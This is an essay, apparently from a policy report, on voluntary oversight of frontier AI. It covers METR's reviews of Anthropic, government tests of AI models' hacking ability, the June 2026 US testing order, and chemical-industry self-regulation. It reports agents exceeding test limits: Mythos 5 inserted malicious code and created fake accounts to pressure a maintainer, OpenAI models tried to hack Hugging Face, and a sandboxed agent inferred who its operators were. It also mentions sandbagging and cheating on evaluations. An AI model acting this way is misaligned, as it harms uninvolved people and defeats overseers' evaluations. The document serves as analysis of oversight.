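Three METR researchers examined the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October. They call their work "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, which included more than the public could see but was still the company's own account. Similarly, a basic Cyber Essentials assessor reads a firm's answers without testing its computers.

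The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026. They reached this view mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. That reason is much less reassuring because it will no longer hold as the models improve. The reviewers judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

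Although the review was only on paper, it also gave Jurkovic and colleagues examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto it. It did neither, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions after Anthropic's comments. Anthropic deserves credit for letting an unflattering review appear. But a veto is a problem even if a company never uses it, because readers of a published review cannot know whether the company has blocked others.

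On October 15 Anthropic announced that it would give six METR staff company hardware, desk space, and nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team has. Anthropic would have no veto over METR's risk analysis, according to the journalist Kanehiro Akinai in *Anthropic gives six METR staff employee-level internal access* (2026).

METR used much broader access for two reports in November on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the company's claim that the risk from automated research was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

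Although access improved, the public could not follow the reasoning. Anthropic could still remove non-public information, and it did so in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), redacting most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers move faster. This concern is reasonable, but it complicates any scheme of public verification, because the evidence that best shows how dangerous a model is may also be commercially valuable or unsafe to publish.

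METR was free to state its conclusions and to disclose that important evidence was missing. Readers of the November assessment therefore have to trust METR's judgement on much of the detail, but this is still better than trusting Anthropic's judgement of itself. The September accord leaves each company to settle such terms with the auditor it hires, including what the auditor may see and what it may tell anyone other than the board.

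## Voluntary government tests of AI hacking ability

Under the September accord, each AI company chooses and hires its own evaluator, but a company that gives a model to a government tester has no such choice. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested advanced models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST. Both measure how well models can hack, among other dangers, and both depend on developers for access to models before release. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a formal but voluntary scheme for such tests. Government testing delayed the wide release of one major model that summer, but the White House has not published the scheme's rules.

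### What a hacking test measures

A cyber capability evaluation tests how well an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. AISI uses two kinds. Narrow tasks each test a specific skill at one of four difficulty levels. "Cyber ranges" are simulated networks with built-in weaknesses, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack by itself.

For example, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on July 16, 2026. A week after the release, the two institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which compares Kimi K3 with leading American models and with GLM-5.2, another model with public weights.

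Part of the assessment used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. Each task starts from a recent flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model already knows about the flaw and has to turn it into a working attack, in roughly these stages:

1. Reach the faulty code and make the program crash.
2. Read and change parts of the computer's memory that should be off limits.
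3. Take control of which instructions the program runs next.
4. Run any code it likes, which lets an attacker take over the target.

The most capable models reached the final stage in 20 of the 41 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 reached it in none. Kimi K3 still scored 32% overall because the benchmark gives credit for partial progress. GLM-5.2, which in June had been the best at hacking among models with public weights, scored 24%.

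The institutes also used a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the most capable American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two best models in earlier tests had completed it six and seven times out of ten.

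To compare models over time, the institutes combine results from many tasks into one score, on a scale that works much like chess ratings. A difference of 400 points means that the stronger model has ten times the odds of solving a given task:

odds for stronger model ÷ odds for weaker model = 10^(difference in points ÷ 400)

If a model solves a task half the time, its odds of success are 1 to 1. A model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 and should solve the task about 91% of the time. A model 200 points higher has odds of about 3.2 to 1 and should solve it about 76% of the time.

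### How far to trust the scores

Kimi K3's combined score has a wider margin of error than the others because it comes from ExploitBench alone. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run. The cyber range result is also imprecise, since one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, assuming every attempt had the same chance of success. The conclusion that Kimi K3 was well behind the best models is more reliable because the exploit tasks and the average progress through the range both support it.

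The range probably makes attacks look easier than they are. It has no defenders, setting off alarms has no consequences for the model, and the designers made sure that a route to the end exists. The model also starts with a foothold inside the network. The institutes therefore concluded only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if somebody directs it to and gives it initial access.

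Other features of the tests could make a model look weaker than it is. Each attempt on the range had a limit of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In separate work, AISI found that raising such limits changes how capable a model appears, so a criminal who let a model use more tokens might succeed where the test attempt failed. A model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting this.

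In July 2026 AISI also reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. If a model gets the answer in a way the testers did not intend, its score may be a poor measure of its skill at the task. Testers can catch some cheating by reading records of what the model did, but not from the success rate alone.

When comparing Kimi K3 with American models, the institutes switched off the American models' safeguards so that refusals would not lower their scores. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. This is the right way to compare what the models can do, but it doesn't measure what a criminal could get from them, because the public versions of the American models have their safeguards on. For an ordinary user, the American models' lead may be smaller than the difference in scores, and Kimi K3 may do better on requests that the American models refuse.

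Even with these limits, the assessment is better evidence than most cybersecurity schemes produce about their members. The testers tested the models directly instead of asking Moonshot or its competitors to describe them, and they published the number of tasks, the number of attempts and the main weaknesses of the method.

### What testers can do without permission

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot prevent a government from testing it, because anyone can download the weights and run the model. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot was due to publish the weights, while the company offered the model as a service. AISI planned further tests once the weights were published. CAISI had already evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.1, a model from another Chinese developer.

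The disadvantage of these tests is that they happen after release. The public had been able to use Kimi K3 for a week when the institutes reported that its safeguards allowed hacking attempts. The warning could still help network defenders, but a developer cannot recall a model's weights once others have downloaded them.

Without the developer's permission, testers of a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private, can use only what the public can use. They need the developer's agreement to test the model before release or with its safeguards off. This access is the main thing governments gain from voluntary agreements.

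The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and to share access, research and staff. In August the American institute signed its first agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. The two institutes published joint evaluations of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and of OpenAI's o1 in December. By May 2026, five developers had agreements with the American institute.

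Britain made similar arrangements. In September 2025, AISI described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as ongoing voluntary collaborations. It signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind that December, and in May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft that covers testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

AISI has published some results for closed models too. It found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at multi-step attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish.

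Developers therefore give government testers access, and the testers use it. Of the four steps from adoption to outcome, an agreement is adoption and a test is a form of verification. But the test measures a property of the model, not whether the company has changed its behavior. A finding that a model is dangerous protects people only if the developer or somebody else acts on it, and the published evaluations cover what models can do in much more detail than what developers did next.

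### What the June 2026 order set up

Trump signed his executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", on June 2, 2026. It was nearly identical to a draft that leaked in May, according to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026). McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the order gave the Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) 60 days to create a classified benchmark for AI models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for using it. The NSA is responsible for electronic spying and for protecting secret government networks.

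eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models* and BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describe the main parts of the process. For a developer that takes part, it should work like this:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials assess the model's hacking ability with the classified benchmark. The NSA's director decides whether it is covered, working with CISA, the Pentagon and White House officials.
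3. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. The final version also added the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes CAISI, to the officials the agencies must consult. Some news reports described the 30 days as the period before public release. BGR reads the period as ending when the trusted partners get the model, so the public might wait longer.

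Thirty days is probably enough for a useful test, since AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 within a week of its release. But they ran a selective set of tests, on a model well behind the leading models. A thorough test of a stronger model would take longer, particularly if the testers had to check for cheating or sandbagging.

The order prohibits a mandatory licence or any requirement for government clearance before release, as Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* notes. It sets no penalty for developers that don't take part. To make joining less risky, it subjects the government's access to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, according to the wording quoted in NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026).

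The law firm Skadden advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days, and warned that the framework could become the basis for more substantial federal oversight (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, 2026). A developer that expects such oversight has a reason to cooperate besides the usual hope of heading off a law, because cooperating lets it influence how the tests work.

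Under the order, an official decides which models are covered. This is an advantage over TSA's voluntary programme for pipelines, in which operators decided which of their own sites were critical and many reported none. However, the process begins only when a developer comes forward, so a company that does not could release a dangerous model before the government had assessed it.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark itself secret, because a developer that knew the tasks could train a model to do well or badly on them, and a detailed account of what the government considers dangerous could help attackers. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether the threshold is strict or lenient, or whether officials have changed it to suit a particular company.

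### The release that waited

The government intervened in a major release before the framework existed. In late June 2026, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the administration's request, as McNeal (2026) reported in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

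The limited launch gave the models to about 20 partners, each of which the government had approved by name, according to Stan's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (2026). CAISI then tested the models further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions. By July 8, about two weeks after the limited launch, the Commerce Department had cleared a wide release. Stan reports that this was the first such arrangement for an American frontier model.

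This is unusually clear evidence of a change in practice. OpenAI very probably would not have restricted the models this way without the request, because it publicly opposed making government previews a permanent requirement, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Rollout To Trusted Partners Following US Government Request*. By contrast, most of the changes that software makers reported under CISA's pledge had other plausible causes.

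It is much less clear that a test result changed anything. OpenAI limited the launch because the government asked it to, before CAISI did its additional testing. CAISI does not appear to have published its findings, and there is no public account of whether OpenAI changed the models or their safeguards in response. The public cannot tell from the two-week delay whether the tests uncovered a serious problem that OpenAI fixed or confirmed what the company had already told officials.

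It is also debatable how voluntary OpenAI's decision was. At the time, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were under legally binding export restrictions. The Commerce Department lifted them on June 30 after reviewing its national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the department had worried that users could get round the models' guardrails. On July 1 users were still waiting for Anthropic to switch the models back on (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*).

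OpenAI could therefore see what the government was able to do to a competitor. No evidence has emerged that officials threatened OpenAI with the same treatment, but they may not have needed to. Although the export restrictions were not part of the voluntary testing scheme, they served as a backstop for it, so it is hard to credit the delay to a voluntary framework alone.

In July the administration also began to decide which organisations could use new frontier models, according to a CNBC report carried in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen the early users of their hacking-capable models themselves, through the programmes Project Glasswing and Daybreak. A White House official told CNBC that the government did not approve private companies' releases, which is consistent with the order's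 ban on compulsory clearance. But if a company waits for the government's answer before releasing a model, the effect is much the same as if approval were required.

Such a delay may give defenders a head start by letting trusted partners use a powerful model to find and fix flaws in their own systems before criminals can use it to find them. The order also created an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which the White House launched with private companies in mid-July to deal with vulnerabilities. It is unknown whether two weeks' access for about 20 partners prevented any attacks. The partners could help answer that by reporting how many serious flaws they found with GPT-5.6 and how many they had fixed by the wide release.

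The public record therefore documents access, tests and a delayed release, but no case in which a government test result led a developer to change a model or hold it back. CAISI could fill much of this gap without revealing secrets by publishing, for each covered model, the date it received access, the date it finished testing, and whether the developer changed anything as a result.

### The unpublished framework

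The agencies met their August 1 deadline. Two days later a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that the government would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

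After the meeting with companies, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework would leave out lower-cost models with public weights. There is some logic to this, because these models have been less capable and the government can test them without permission once they are released. But in the summer of 2026, AISI found that recent open models were four to seven months behind closed models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Testing before release is also most valuable for open models, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

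The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project had sued for documents about it under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. But at the end of October, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

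As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have published the framework or a list of the companies that have joined. Outsiders therefore cannot count adopters, which is normally the easiest thing to measure about a voluntary scheme. CISA published its software pledge and the names of the signatories, though it kept an incomplete record of progress under the pledge.

There is less reason to keep the framework secret than the benchmark. It is hard to see the harm in publishing the rules that set which developers may take part, how long the government keeps access, who sees the results, and what officials may ask a company to do about them. A developer deciding whether to join would also want to know whether its competitors get the same terms.

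### Britain's place in the queue

AISI cannot require American companies to submit models for testing. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without first submitting it to AISI. Jones reports that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. Only selected American organisations could use the model, and Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to others, including partners abroad. AISI still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that week.

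Later that month the White House asked both companies not to give AISI their latest models until American authorities had tested them, according to reports summarised in Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). The companies had launched the models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on September 22. A senior American official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The administration wanted American systems to be secure before anyone shared the models with partners, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

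That concern is understandable if a model can find unfixed flaws in American networks. But the two governments had agreed in 2024 to share access, and the request meant that a developer willing to work with AISI might have to wait for a third party's permission. Once the new models were on sale, AISI could presumably use the public versions, as it had used the hosted version of Kimi K3. But it would have had to work around their safeguards, which makes it harder to measure the most a model can do.

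*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that the administration had reversed its request by October 11. American developers could again give AISI early access without displeasing Washington. The episode lasted only a few weeks, but it shows how fragile this kind of access is, since AISI lost and regained it because of what Washington asked of developers.

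### When tests reached real targets

The tests themselves carry risks. In July 2026 AISI discovered that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people unconnected to the test. In the most serious case, according to AISI (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI, which disclosed the incident in August, says it caused no real-world harm.

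In the same month, OpenAI's models also tried to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which fended them off with some effort, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their models went beyond a test environment. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House finished its framework only weeks after agents had breached companies.

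One earlier warning came in April 2026, when AISI described an experiment in which it put an AI agent in a sandbox, a sealed environment meant to isolate a program from other systems. Despite the precautions, the agent worked out that AISI was running it, inferred who its human operator was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. This was much less serious than an attack, but it showed that the sandbox revealed more to the agent than staff had intended.

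After the July incident AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it reported on October 1 that it could resume most of its evaluation work. With support from the NCSC, it had made the three changes that it had promised in August:

- It tightened its controls on agents' access to the internet.
- It introduced monitoring of evaluations while they run, so that staff can see a problem as it develops.
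- It reassessed the design of the evaluations and of the environments in which they take place.

AISI described this as the first phase of the work. It deserves credit for disclosing an embarrassing incident and for pausing its riskiest tests until it had made changes. But nobody outside AISI and the NCSC seems to have checked the new controls, so outsiders mostly have to rely on AISI's own account of them, much as they rely on developers' accounts of their safeguards.

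Tests need tighter controls, but these can make them less realistic. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. A test without that access is safer but may underestimate what a model could do for a criminal who imposes no such limits. Monitoring helps only if the people watching can recognise an unauthorised action and stop it quickly.

Containment also affects whether developers take part. A company that hands over an unreleased model with its safeguards off must trust the tester to contain it, and an incident at a government institute gives a reluctant company a defensible reason to delay. So far there is no sign that any developer refused AISI access because of the July incident, and the interruption in September had a different cause.

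OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, while AISI's riskiest evaluations were still paused, and rated the model's cyber capability as "critical". AISI tested it that week, presumably without those evaluations. On September 28 it published results from safer tests that used simulations instead of real targets. In these simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. AISI may have told OpenAI about this sooner, but the public found out more than three weeks after the model's release.

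## What made the difference, and what carries over to AI testing

The table compares the eight cases. The fifth column lists what a firm lost by not joining or, where joining was mandatory, by not complying.

| Case | Who joined | The promise | Who checked | Cost of staying out | Best evidence on practice | Best evidence on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Unknown in most sectors | Each firm set its own target | Usually nobody | Little, unless a customer or regulator required it | Water utilities that received help went from 38% to 50% of activities | None |
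| Cyber Essentials | About 3% of British employers, but half of large ones | Five controls, with serious updates within 14 days | An assessor, who tests systems only at the higher level | Some public and private contracts | Firms described weaknesses that certification had exposed | 92% fewer insurance claims, by an unpublished method |
| Hospitals | All had a legal minimum and chose how much more to do | "Reasonable" measures | Occasional federal audits | Federal payments, for those that did not attest | Hospitals that joined data exchanges adopted more security software | Fewer breaches by outsiders soon after attesting |
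| Secure by Design pledge | 367 software makers | Good-faith effort on seven goals | Nobody | Almost nothing | Okta found exceptions to its own default settings | None |
| Pipelines before May 2021 | Most invited companies | Guidelines, which operators applied as they saw fit | TSA, by invitation | Nothing | None, because TSA did not track its advice | One shutdown at a company that had postponed a review |
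| Defence suppliers | All that held restricted information | 110 controls and a score | Government assessors, for a few | Contracts, and a small risk of prosecution | Three-quarters of 220 assessed suppliers lacked baseline controls | None |
| AI safety pledges | 16, 20 and then 6 companies | Vague in 2023, a document with a date in 2024, auditors in 2026 | Outside researchers, and evaluators the companies chose | Some reputation | 12 of 20 Seoul signatories had published a framework a month after the deadline | None |
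| Government AI tests | Five developers by May 2026, with no public list since | Early access to models | CAISI and AISI | Nothing formal | OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners for two weeks | None |

Only Cyber Essentials and the hospitals have outcome figures that cover more than one company, and differences between the firms that certify and those that don't could explain much of the Cyber Essentials figure. Eight cases are also too few to separate the possible causes of success, because four conditions, each present or absent, make 16 combinations, and several of these schemes only partly meet a condition. The table is more useful for finding schemes that met a condition and failed anyway, or lacked it and still changed something.

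### Specific promises and outside checks

The AI developers responded most visibly to the Seoul pledge, which asked for a document by a set date. NIST lets each firm set its own target, and auditors found very little to count. This suggests that specific promises work better, but the defence suppliers don't fit that pattern well. They had the most precise duty in the table, with a points value for each control, and most of those examined fell short. This precision made the shortfall measurable but didn't prevent it. Precision can also direct effort to the wrong place. Most Seoul signatories produced the document, but two of them later weakened the promise to stop that gave it force.

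Outside checks have a better record, mainly because the checkers kept finding problems. But there were changes in two cases without much checking. Hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders after attesting to their security, although the attestation required little more than a "YES". OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 before CAISI had done its additional tests. In both cases the government had another source of influence. For the hospitals it was money, and for OpenAI it was the recent example of export restrictions on a competitor.

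### Backstops and help

Those two cases make a backstop look like the most important condition, and the pipeline case supports this, since Colonial postponed its review when it faced no consequences for doing so. Defence suppliers also had a backstop, but many ignored it, and a rough calculation suggests this was because a severe penalty achieves little when the offence is unlikely to be discovered. MORSECORP paid $4.6 million over its false score. A supplier that put its own chance of the same fate at 1% would expect to lose $46,000, less than half of the $102,000 that the defence department thought a small company would spend on its first outside assessment. The chance of getting caught would have to exceed about 2% before the expected penalty matched the cost of the assessment alone, and fixing missing controls would add to that cost.

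The hospital research is the hardest evidence to reconcile with the case for backstops, because Kwon and Johnson found that voluntary investment was associated with a smaller reduction in security failures where a law put pressure on the organisation. But in the same model the law itself was associated with a lower risk of failure, so the finding doesn't show that pressure made security worse overall.

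The evidence that help with implementation works is modest but fairly consistent. Assisted water utilities improved, organisations reduced their exposure after CISA began scanning them, and compliance helped the least mature hospitals most. However, the first two groups had asked for help, which weakens the evidence. TSA's reviews were also a form of help, but Colonial repeatedly postponed them, which shows the limits of an offer that a company can put off.

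### A better-measured case: Responsible Care

None of these schemes has a measure of harm that every firm must report whether or not it joins, which is what a researcher would most want. The American chemical industry does have one, because plants have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the EPA since 1987. In 1989 the industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a voluntary programme meant to repair the industry's reputation, which was badly damaged when a disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people.

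Members of Responsible Care took on more than 100 management practices but set their own targets for pollution. They assessed themselves each year with no outside check, and each firm's chief executive signed the result. The association ran workshops and offered help to slow members. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". There was hardly any enforcement, and the association had expelled nobody for failing to comply.

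King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and measured how far the plant was above or below the prediction:

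relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions predicted for a plant of that size and type

Firms that joined were larger and better known, and they polluted more than predicted, whereas the usual worry is that cleaner firms volunteer. Polluting firms had more to gain from the programme's good reputation and its advice.

After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox instead compared each firm with its own record, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That comparison relies only on firms that joined or left during the study, and few did, since membership grew only from 130 to 160. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that the programme did harm, and more confident that it did not speed up members' progress.

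However, the whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and non-members' cuts sped up after 1990 while members' continued at the same pace. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn public attention to the firms outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members understates what the programme achieved.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with the selection effect more directly. Their method relies on whole companies joining Responsible Care, while pollution happens at particular plants. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If regulators in New Jersey press Dow to clean up a plant there, Dow has more reason to join, but that pressure does not by itself affect a Dow plant in Louisiana. Conditions at a firm's other plants can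 therefore help predict membership without directly affecting the plant under study. The method fails if cleaner technology spreads between plants, which they tested for statistically.

Across 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. All plants together were cutting pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase would cancel between three and four years of progress. The exact size of the increase is less reliable than its direction. The earlier draft, which used 2,735 plants, also found no average reduction, but it found increases of 7% to 9% only in some versions of the analysis. In all this work, members did not reduce their pollution faster than other firms.

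The evidence on accidents is different. In a companion study of 2,963 plants, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership reduced accidents by 69.3%, or 2.99 a year for every 100 plants. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction was only 0.66, or about 15% from the same starting level. The true effect is therefore very uncertain, but both estimates favour the programme, which is evidence against the view that self-regulation without penalties achieves nothing.

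One possible explanation is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and kills its own workers, whereas neighbours breathe most of the emissions. A company will use free advice on a problem that already harms it. AI developers' incentives may also vary by risk. They have their own reasons to stop an agent from escaping a test and embarrassing them, but weaker reasons to accept a delay that mainly protects other people's networks.

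### When outside certification arrived

The trade association later added the missing check. It announced mandatory outside certification in 2002 and launched it in 2005, according to a 2013 draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado. Independent auditors had to visit every member's headquarters and plants by the end of 2007, and certificates lasted three years. The auditors certified that a company had a system for managing its environmental and safety performance, but they did not require any particular level of emissions.

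In the published version, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared the change in emissions at members' plants after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants. They used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect.

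These results don't rule out a modest benefit, especially for accidents, which are rare. According to the 2013 draft, government rules covered 13% of the original Responsible Care activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002, so certified members may have had to do little that other firms did not. The draft also cites two careful studies of ISO 14001, a similar certificate for environmental management, which found that certified plants cut pollution more than others. Auditing a management system can therefore be useful, but the Responsible Care results are a reason not to assume that an outside auditor is enough.

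King has since argued in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes share three features: an outside threat, impartial evaluation, and a forum for changing the rules. The piece also cites a federal report that credits his work with Lenox for helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise". The two certification studies make that hard to accept on emissions and accidents.

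A more encouraging precedent is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body. King and Lenox cite the scholar Joseph Rees, who judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It had few members, they competed little with one another, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", backed it. The institute twice gave the commission its own assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. These assessments measured how safely the company was operating, and the commission had the power to act on them. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete fiercely.

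### How a hacking test differs from a security standard

There are so few developers that full participation is a realistic aim. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House was publicly pressing Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others already did. An administration can easily name and telephone one missing AI developer, which the British government cannot do with every small firm that lacks a Cyber Essentials certificate. Full participation would also remove the selection effect, since no developer would have refused, but it would leave researchers without a comparison group, so they would need another way to tell whether the tests did any good.

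A test of an AI model measures a capability, whereas an assessment against a security standard checks whether a firm has put a control in place. A company that fails a Cyber Essentials test knows what to fix, for example by installing updates. A developer whose model is excellent at hacking has not necessarily done anything wrong, and many of its customers pay for that skill to find flaws in their own software. The score alone does not determine what the developer should do next, so a testing scheme has to specify that separately.

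The result also depends on how hard the testers try. Suppose a model can complete an attack in 5% of attempts. The chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so testers who stopped at ten would probably conclude that the model cannot do it. After 60 attempts, the chance of missing the ability falls to about 5%. A criminal can keep trying for as long as the money lasts, and better tools or instructions may raise the success rate. A low score is therefore a minimum estimate of what the model can do. Developers usually know best how to get the most out of their own models, so in AI testing, firms have to give the government much of the help with implementation.

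Secrecy makes public checking harder than it was for chemical emissions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both helps to set the classified standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. King and Lenox thought self-regulation needed "informed outsiders" who could investigate individual firms, but here most outsiders cannot see the standard, let alone the results.

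Delaying a release hurts a developer more than most security checks hurt a firm. A company can sell its products as usual while an assessor reads its questionnaire, but a developer that holds back a model for 30 days loses part of its lead. AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, so 30 days would use up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead. If every closed developer waits the same time, none loses ground to another, but a single developer that refuses gains on the others. This gives developers a stronger incentive to stay out of testing than firms had in any of the cybersecurity cases.

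Finally, users can remove an open model's safeguards, so testers have to measure what the model can do without them. Testers also have to finish before the weights are published, because nobody can recall them afterward. This is an argument against the planned exemption for lower-cost open models.

### The backstops that already exist

Because the June 2026 order compels nobody, any pressure to cooperate has to come from other laws and powers.

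The European Union has the broadest powers. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission's powers begin too late to cover the incidents that prompted its interest.

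In the United States, the most useful backstop for testing is SB 53, the California law that makes the largest developers follow their published safety frameworks. A framework must also describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for these companies. The law is still useful because breaking a voluntary promise may become illegal once a developer writes it into its framework. The developer can still rewrite the framework, but it must publish the change and justify it within 30 days.

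Private lawsuits may cost firms more than fines. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action over its models' hacking of Hugging Face, and that the plaintiffs argue the models' autonomy is no defence. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". But courts act after the harm is done, and a ruling in the OpenAI case could be years away.

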